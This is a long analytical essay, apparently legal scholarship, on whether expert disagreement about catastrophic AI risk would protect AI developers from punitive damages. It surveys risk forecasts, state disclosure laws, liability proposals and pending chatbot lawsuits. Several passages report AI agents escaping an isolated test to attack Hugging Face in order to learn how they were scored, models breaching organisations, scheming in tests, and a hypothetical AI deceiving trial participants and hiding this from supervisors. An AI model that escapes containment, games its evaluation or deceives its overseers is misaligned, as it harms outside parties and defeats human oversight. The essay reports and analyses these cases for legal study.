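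Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the experiments in the wider research programme to which Viscusi's work belonged. Exxon had funded much of that research and cited it while appealing a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but Vidmar set the funding aside. In one experiment, which Viscusi did not conduct, the "trial" was a single page of thirteen sentences, only two of which gave the defendant's side. That does not discredit the car study, but people who answer a survey also hear no witnesses and no full defence of the company's calculation, whereas a real defendant could call an engineer to explain why the improvement would have saved nobody.

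Other reviewers thought the policy conclusions went too far. Steven Garber, in *Punitive Damages and Deterrence of Efficiency-Promoting Analysis*, called the argument and evidence "far from compelling". Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, agreed that many of the programme's findings fitted other research, but thought their presentation was slanted. Viscusi told Vidmar that he wanted to abolish punitive damages only for dangers that specific federal safety rules already cover.

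The distinction between p and q suggests another explanation for the car experiment. A risk analysis proves that the company knew about the danger. Jurors who read about an analysis therefore had better evidence of awareness than those who didn't, unless the version without one made the company's knowledge equally clear. Under the law, awareness is a reason for punishment, so some of the extra severity may have been correct. This would not explain why a higher value of life led to a larger award, which remains the most troubling of Viscusi's results.

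If companies expect jurors to react as Viscusi found, they have a reason not to write down a probability. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, he blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for one company's failure to think systematically about safety, and proposes legal protection for such analyses. Protection would encourage companies to study dangers before selling a product. But if it kept the analyses from juries, it would also hide the best evidence against a company that found a large danger and sold the product anyway. Under a narrower rule, courts would admit the analyses and tell jurors that estimating a risk is not itself misconduct.

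## What AI developers and experts have said about catastrophic risk

AI companies may fear how jurors would treat a written risk estimate, but their leaders and employees have estimated the odds of disaster in interviews, surveys and social media posts. A catastrophe probability is a stated chance that advanced AI will cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Published figures range from nearly zero to near certainty, partly because people are answering different questions. One person's 10 percent may be the chance of extinction within a decade, while another's may be the chance of a lasting loss of human power at any time in the future.

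### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

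The main question was how likely respondents thought AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is the 2023 wording, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2023, 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. In the newest round, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

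The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is 14 percent. The median is the better guide to a typical researcher's view. It has doubled since 2023, but that probably overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the mean rose by only two percentage points.

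The question sets no deadline and covers outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. Many news stories missed the second point. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described headlines that reported the 2023 result as a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The exact wording of the question seems to matter less than one might expect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions used in 2023 produced a median of 5 percent, and the other produced 10 percent.

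A low response rate is a bigger worry, since the people who reply may differ from those who don't. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the 2023 round for this bias and took steps to reduce it. The direction of any remaining bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a very similar question with a mean of 50.5 percent.

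Researchers who put the chance of disaster at 10 percent don't necessarily treat it as their main concern. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent saw false information as a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

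Respondents also split evenly over which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend, but the newer one makes it harder to describe such worries as fringe.

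### Forecasts of defined events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It defines its events more tightly than AI Impacts does. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert gave these chances:

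| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes its scenario comes true, so neither gives an overall forecast. Someone who thought only these two scenarios were possible, and gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1.8 percent (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1). Someone certain of rapid progress would put it at 5 percent. A company that tells investors to expect rapid progress would therefore look inconsistent if it quoted the top row in its defence.

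The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of event, but in an earlier tournament they had been far less worried about extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, says superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent, compared with 6 percent among experts.

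In a third project, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Because an economic loss with no deaths would count, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in this study is hardly comparable with a 10 percent chance of extinction.

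### What named people have said

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his estimate correctly, but the summary above the article changed the period to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

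Other estimates followed. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that agrees with most of Coxon's warning, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the group is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes the time spans and conditions attached to some of the estimates. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Older statements appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial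 Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2026) | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind (2026) | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated | SMARTmania |
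| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2026) | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (2026, as reported) | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2023) | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None stated | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
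| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |

Lists of such numbers can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 46 percent for Paul Christiano, who once led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, and more than 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's figure comes from a 2023 post, where it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in that period at 20 percent. In September 2026 he gave no number, but said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

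At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S."

Company leaders have also acknowledged the danger without putting a number on it. In 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign the statement.

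AI executives have publicly acknowledged a danger, whereas cigarette companies publicly denied one that some of their own scientists accepted. But in the post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He named nobody in that passage, so his claim is mainly a reason to look for emails and minutes that might confirm it.

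### Why the experts disagree

Much of the disagreement is about timing. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave this an even chance of happening by 2061, and respondents to the newest survey gave it an even chance by 2042. When asked when machines could automate every occupation, the newest respondents answered 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain this 56-year gap, which was 69 years in the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives this century at all.

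Predictions of short timelines often assume that AI will speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most of this research within a few years, which could compress years of progress into months and lead to a loss of human control. It also acknowledges much uncertainty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether such a process was possible, when it might start and how dangerous it would be.

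The experts also disagree about whether capable systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that the goals developers train into a system won't remain the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. A more modest worry is that a system will pursue the goal people gave it by dangerous or illegal means. There is now some evidence for this second claim, and a sceptic can accept it while rejecting the first. In January 2025, the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, recorded a wider split over loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but took it seriously because of how bad it would be.

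A hostile and very capable AI system would still need a way to kill people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it might trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that building a pathogen requires getting many delicate steps right, and that drug design would be easy if it didn't. This is a good reason not to treat a clever design as a finished weapon, but it is less reassuring if the system can get skilled people to do the laboratory work.

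How optimistic people are about AI depends a great deal on whether they expect a warning before a catastrophe. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to provoke protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less sure. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave governments and the public less time to adapt.

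Finally, experts disagree about whether these estimates are meaningful. No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, as they can for car crashes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable and predictions of doom are not. Hinton endorsed the 10 percent figure but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two statements are compatible, because a person can make an honest guess without measuring anything, but the second makes the figure much easier to attack.

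Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A developer could cite this to show that its own chief executive's public statements were unusually alarming, but it would then have to explain why the executive made them.

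Fewer than half of AI Impacts' respondents expressed substantial concern about catastrophe from misaligned AI, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes too far in claiming a "broad consensus" that it is a significant threat. There is wider agreement that the chance of such a catastrophe is too high to ignore and that safety research deserves more support, which 72 percent of those respondents favoured. Experts and developers still disagree about how large the chance is, whether anyone can usefully estimate it and how soon the danger might arrive.

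### The developers' published assessments

Developers test the specific models they are about to release, which gives them more direct evidence about those products than surveys of general opinion about AI. They publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, faults and safeguards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists Risk Reports that Anthropic published in February and August 2026, along with its April system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The August report is redacted, so Anthropic has a fuller account of the same risks than the public has seen.

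These assessments usually test whether a model has crossed a threshold rather than estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards.

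Developers have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a capability threshold without being sure that it had. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions show that both companies knew of a possible danger and took it seriously, but not that they thought the harm probable. Both assessments concerned what the models could do before safeguards were applied.

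In 2026, according to NDTV, Anthropic and Google disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model, which some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities. On June 12, the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

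### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public may never see these summaries.

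The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, engaging in serious criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Such an incident is much closer in scale to the smaller disaster, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought more likely than not by 2050, than to human extinction. A developer could therefore sincerely think extinction very unlikely and still have a catastrophic risk to report.

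SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law requires a company to state the probability of a catastrophe.

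### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the outside world. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the intrusion while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

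The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. At OpenAI's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. They and OpenAI published their reports on August 26. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

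Before July, researchers had seen models scheme in tests, so OpenAI could not have said that nobody had raised the possibility of such behaviour. From July 20, OpenAI knew from an event in its own records, and not only from researchers' discussions, that hundreds of its agents could coordinate, escape a supposedly isolated test and attack another company without its staff noticing. Other developers learned this when OpenAI made it public. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

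The incident supports the claim that agents may pursue a goal by means nobody authorised. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, since the agents were taking a hacking test and nothing in METR's account suggests they were trying to hurt anyone. It might not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The statute's definition mostly requires death or injury, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

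In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and having governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. Irving thought this was not enough. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which they face a pure coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own.

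## Would expert disagreement protect an AI developer?

To win punitive damages, a plaintiff must normally prove that the AI developer knew of the danger that caused her particular injury. Experts' disagreement about the risk of human extinction from AI has little bearing on whether a company knew that its chatbot was encouraging suicidal teenagers. A developer could be right that extinction is very unlikely and still have consciously disregarded the danger to the plaintiff.

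### Which danger the developer must have known about

Maryland's courts apply this principle strictly. In the asbestos cases, proof that a company knew installers were getting sick did not establish that it knew of a danger to bystanders. By the same reasoning, a developer that feared its model might help terrorists make a virus did not necessarily know that the model might tell a diabetic to take too much insulin. The diabetic therefore can't use the company's fear of terrorism to prove that it knew of the insulin risk, and the company can't answer her claim with experts who doubt that AI will ever help terrorists.

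Judges may also want to keep the wider debate over AI's dangers out of the courtroom. In Elon Musk's suit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become such a debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). A judge would have even more reason to exclude it from an injury case, because a chief executive's remark that AI might kill everyone would not help jurors understand anything about insulin but might make them want to punish him.

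The debate about extinction becomes relevant to an injury claim when the injury resembles something that pessimists have predicted. Suppose an AI agent gets round its operator's controls and hurts someone. Researchers have long warned that capable systems might do this, and their warnings are some evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A test that the developer's own model had failed would be much better evidence. Sceptics about extinction may be little help to the developer, because a scientist who doubts that AI could build a pathogen may still expect agents to evade controls.

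### Punishing a disaster that did not happen

The chance of extinction would matter much more if courts could punish a developer for a disaster that it risked but did not cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed this in January 2024 and was still presenting the idea in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster would bankrupt the developer.

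The prospect of bankruptcy weakens the incentive to be careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other. If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

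Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make developers pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

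This award covers the full risk only if a successful lawsuit was certain to follow. If one such deployment in ten led to a successful suit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating $2 billion of risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. That is twice the size of the largest insurance policies now available, by Weil's estimate in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

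Under this scheme, expert disagreement would affect the size of the award rather than whether the developer owes one. If the plaintiffs' expert put the probability at 0.2 percent and the defendant's put it at 0.0002 percent, the punitive damages in the clinical trial case could range from $2 million to $2 billion. Very small probabilities could also greatly increase the award. In the interview, Weil imagined a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, although the second is a hundred times less likely and much harder to estimate.

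Weil told the AXRP podcast that jurors would ask how risky the developer should have thought this system was when deploying it, and would not have to estimate the chance that AI in general will cause extinction. The way the system failed would give them some evidence. He also argues that jurors need only be roughly right, as long as they don't err consistently in one direction. That condition may be hard to meet. In Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors handled risk worst when a large loss had a low probability.

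Weil accepts that current law does not allow such awards. The law requires malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs will be unable to prove in most AI cases, and there is no precedent for calculating an award from injuries that never occurred. He believes state courts have the power to change these rules but would prefer legislation, because developers would then know the rules in advance.

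*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections. The proposal is unprecedented and may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Injuries that are reliably linked to catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would improvise their estimates, which would vary widely. Developers would also learn so little from the awards about what to fix that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

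The due process objection is serious because the punitive damages in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit multiples that the U.S. Supreme Court favours. Weil partly concedes the point about finding linked injuries in *The limits of liability* (2024), where he says his scheme would not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first. His best reply is that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and a jury would at least make its estimate after seeing the system fail.

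Trout would replace the lawsuits with compulsory government insurance. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts that includes the developers themselves. The government would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. It could also leave out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, so that the developer gains nothing by giving a low number. Expert disagreement would then help set the fee, and no court would need to decide which experts were right. Nobody could collect on this insurance after human extinction, so it would help against the worst outcomes only by making developers more careful beforehand.

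### The developer's best case

Under current law, expert disagreement helps a developer most when it concerns the specific danger that caused the injury. Suppose someone uses a model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. Before the attack, some qualified scientists had said that the laboratory work was too difficult for a model's advice to make much difference, while others had thought the danger was real. The developer had published its test results, let outside evaluators examine the model, and spent heavily on filters to block dangerous requests. Before the release, its managers had written that they found the sceptics more convincing, and explained why.

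This developer is in a similar position to the talc company in *Echeverria*. Independent experts were divided, the developer had no private information about the danger, and its stated view matched some of theirs. The developer had also done more than the talc company, which never warned its customers about the dispute. Its managers' low estimate was respectable, since many forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few years at 1 percent or less. A California judge should probably reject punitive damages on these facts, even if the jury finds negligence.

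A developer's decision to release a product is harder to call despicable when the product is useful. Ramakrishnan points out that a model able to find software flaws may help criminals attack computer systems but help defenders even more. A manager who releases such a model knows that some people will misuse it, but if he honestly believes it will prevent more attacks than it causes, he is not indifferent to other people's safety.

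But lawyers may dispute how independent the experts are. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading groups that test models were founded by former employees of AI companies and still employ many of them. Some probably still own shares in their old employers, and the groups rely on the companies for access to models. He raises this because plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, but it is also a problem for the defence, because a tester who owns stock in the defendant is a less convincing sceptic than a government scientist. These ties don't always favour the companies, because some of the most alarmed people in the field are former employees.

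Spending on safety also has to address the danger in question. A developer that spent $500 million on preventing biological weapons has shown that it cares about some risks, which is modest evidence of good character. But that spending does not answer a claim by a teenager's parents if nobody tested how the chatbot responds to talk of suicide.

### The plaintiff's best case

The plaintiff's case is strongest when it doesn't depend on the long-run risk from AI. Her lawyers would start with the chief executive's public statements that AI is dangerous, which would make it hard for him to claim that he had never thought about safety. They would then produce a private test in which the model failed in the way that later injured her, and a message showing that an officer read the result before the release. An expert's estimate that the chance of extinction is 0.01 percent would then be irrelevant,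 because the test did not concern extinction.

Without the test or other evidence about the product, the plaintiff can use the public statements to show only that an executive worried about AI in general. An executive who says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone may be thinking of systems that nobody has built yet, and he can also believe that his company's current chatbot is harmless.

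A developer might admit that its model's behaviour was dangerous but argue that nobody knew how to predict or prevent it. Weil thinks this argument could defeat a negligence claim, because no court could name a precaution that would have worked. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a company can be negligent in releasing a product at all if the remaining danger is too great. He adds that a developer which defended its release by saying it couldn't reduce the danger "would invite a punitive damages award". In the cases he found over a model's dangerous behaviour, no developer had tried this defence, and all had said that they took reasonable precautions.

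His warning is sound if the danger was serious and the developer told nobody. It goes too far if the remaining danger was small and the developer disclosed it, because a company that cannot make a product perfectly safe does not necessarily despise the people who use it.

AI executives have publicly warned about the dangers of their technology, whereas smokers needed the tobacco companies' files to expose similar concerns. A plaintiff suing an AI developer may therefore not need a leaked memo to show that its executives took the danger seriously, but she would have trouble proving that they concealed it.

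In an AI case, the developer's private files might even help its defence. A chief executive who told reporters that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might have called the figure a guess in emails, or said that it did not apply to anything the company was selling. Jurors could accept the emails as his real opinion, or decide that he says whatever suits his audience.

A developer could still repeat the tobacco companies' conduct on a smaller scale. It might warn the public about some future system while assuring hospitals that its current one is safe, even though its own tests show otherwise. The warning would be no defence, and might make the false assurance more believable by giving the company a reputation for frankness.

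### The social media verdict

Juries have already considered disputed science about software, most importantly in *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation. It also found that both had acted with malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026).

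Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) observed that the verdict showed how hard it is to determine how much social media is to blame for young people's distress. The Daily Journal reported that the jury deliberated into a ninth day and split 10 to 2 on questions about negligence. But malice in California requires actual awareness of the danger, so the jury must have found that the companies knew enough to deserve punishment despite the uncertainty about causation.

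Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial on June 9. She also denied the companies judgment notwithstanding the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the plaintiff, quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta's operation of Instagram involved "a willful and conscious disregard". Kuhl could have weighed the evidence herself, as the trial judge in *Echeverria* did, but she let the verdict stand.

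The case is encouraging for people who sue AI developers, but its value as a precedent is limited. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeal court would have to ask whether a reasonable jury could have found malice highly probable. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) noted that the punishment was tiny for companies each worth trillions of dollars.

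AI developers may also try another of the companies' defences, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl ruled that neither this law nor the First Amendment barred claims about addictive design features, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026). A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer would find it harder to describe them as somebody else's speech.

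### Allegations against chatbot developers

The estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who killed himself, filed the best-known chatbot suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco in August 2025. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, it also alleges that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of the GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. In its answer that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also said that Raine already had a mental illness. These are the parties' claims, not court findings.

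If the allegations about Altman are true, they would help prove that someone senior enough was responsible, because he runs the company. But they show only that he knew the testing was incomplete. To prove that he was aware of the danger that killed Raine, the family would need evidence that staff had warned him about conversations with suicidal users, or at least that he knew of the problem from elsewhere. Without it, the case for punishment would resemble the tampon case *West*, in which the company knew of a related hazard and chose not to investigate. OpenAI directly answers the charge of awareness by claiming that the model passed tests of its effects on mental health, but this answer would be much weaker if the family proved that OpenAI had cut those tests short.

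Extinction forecasts are irrelevant here. Experts might still disagree about whether chatbots make vulnerable people more likely to kill themselves, and whether this chatbot affected this boy. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be lenient about proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they have been in some other injury cases. That would make compensation easier to win, but it should not lower the standard of proof for what OpenAI's managers knew.

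Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations, and the complaint in *First County Bank v. OpenAI* also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida refused in 2025 to accept that a chatbot falls outside product liability law. That ruling may help plaintiffs win compensation without proving negligence, but they would still have to prove the developer's state of mind to win punitive damages.

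The number of suits grew quickly in October 2026, though the new claims are also only allegations. On October 14, eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, filed separate suits against OpenAI using the same lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble ones that Meta had settled in August. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

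### Two developers and the same injury

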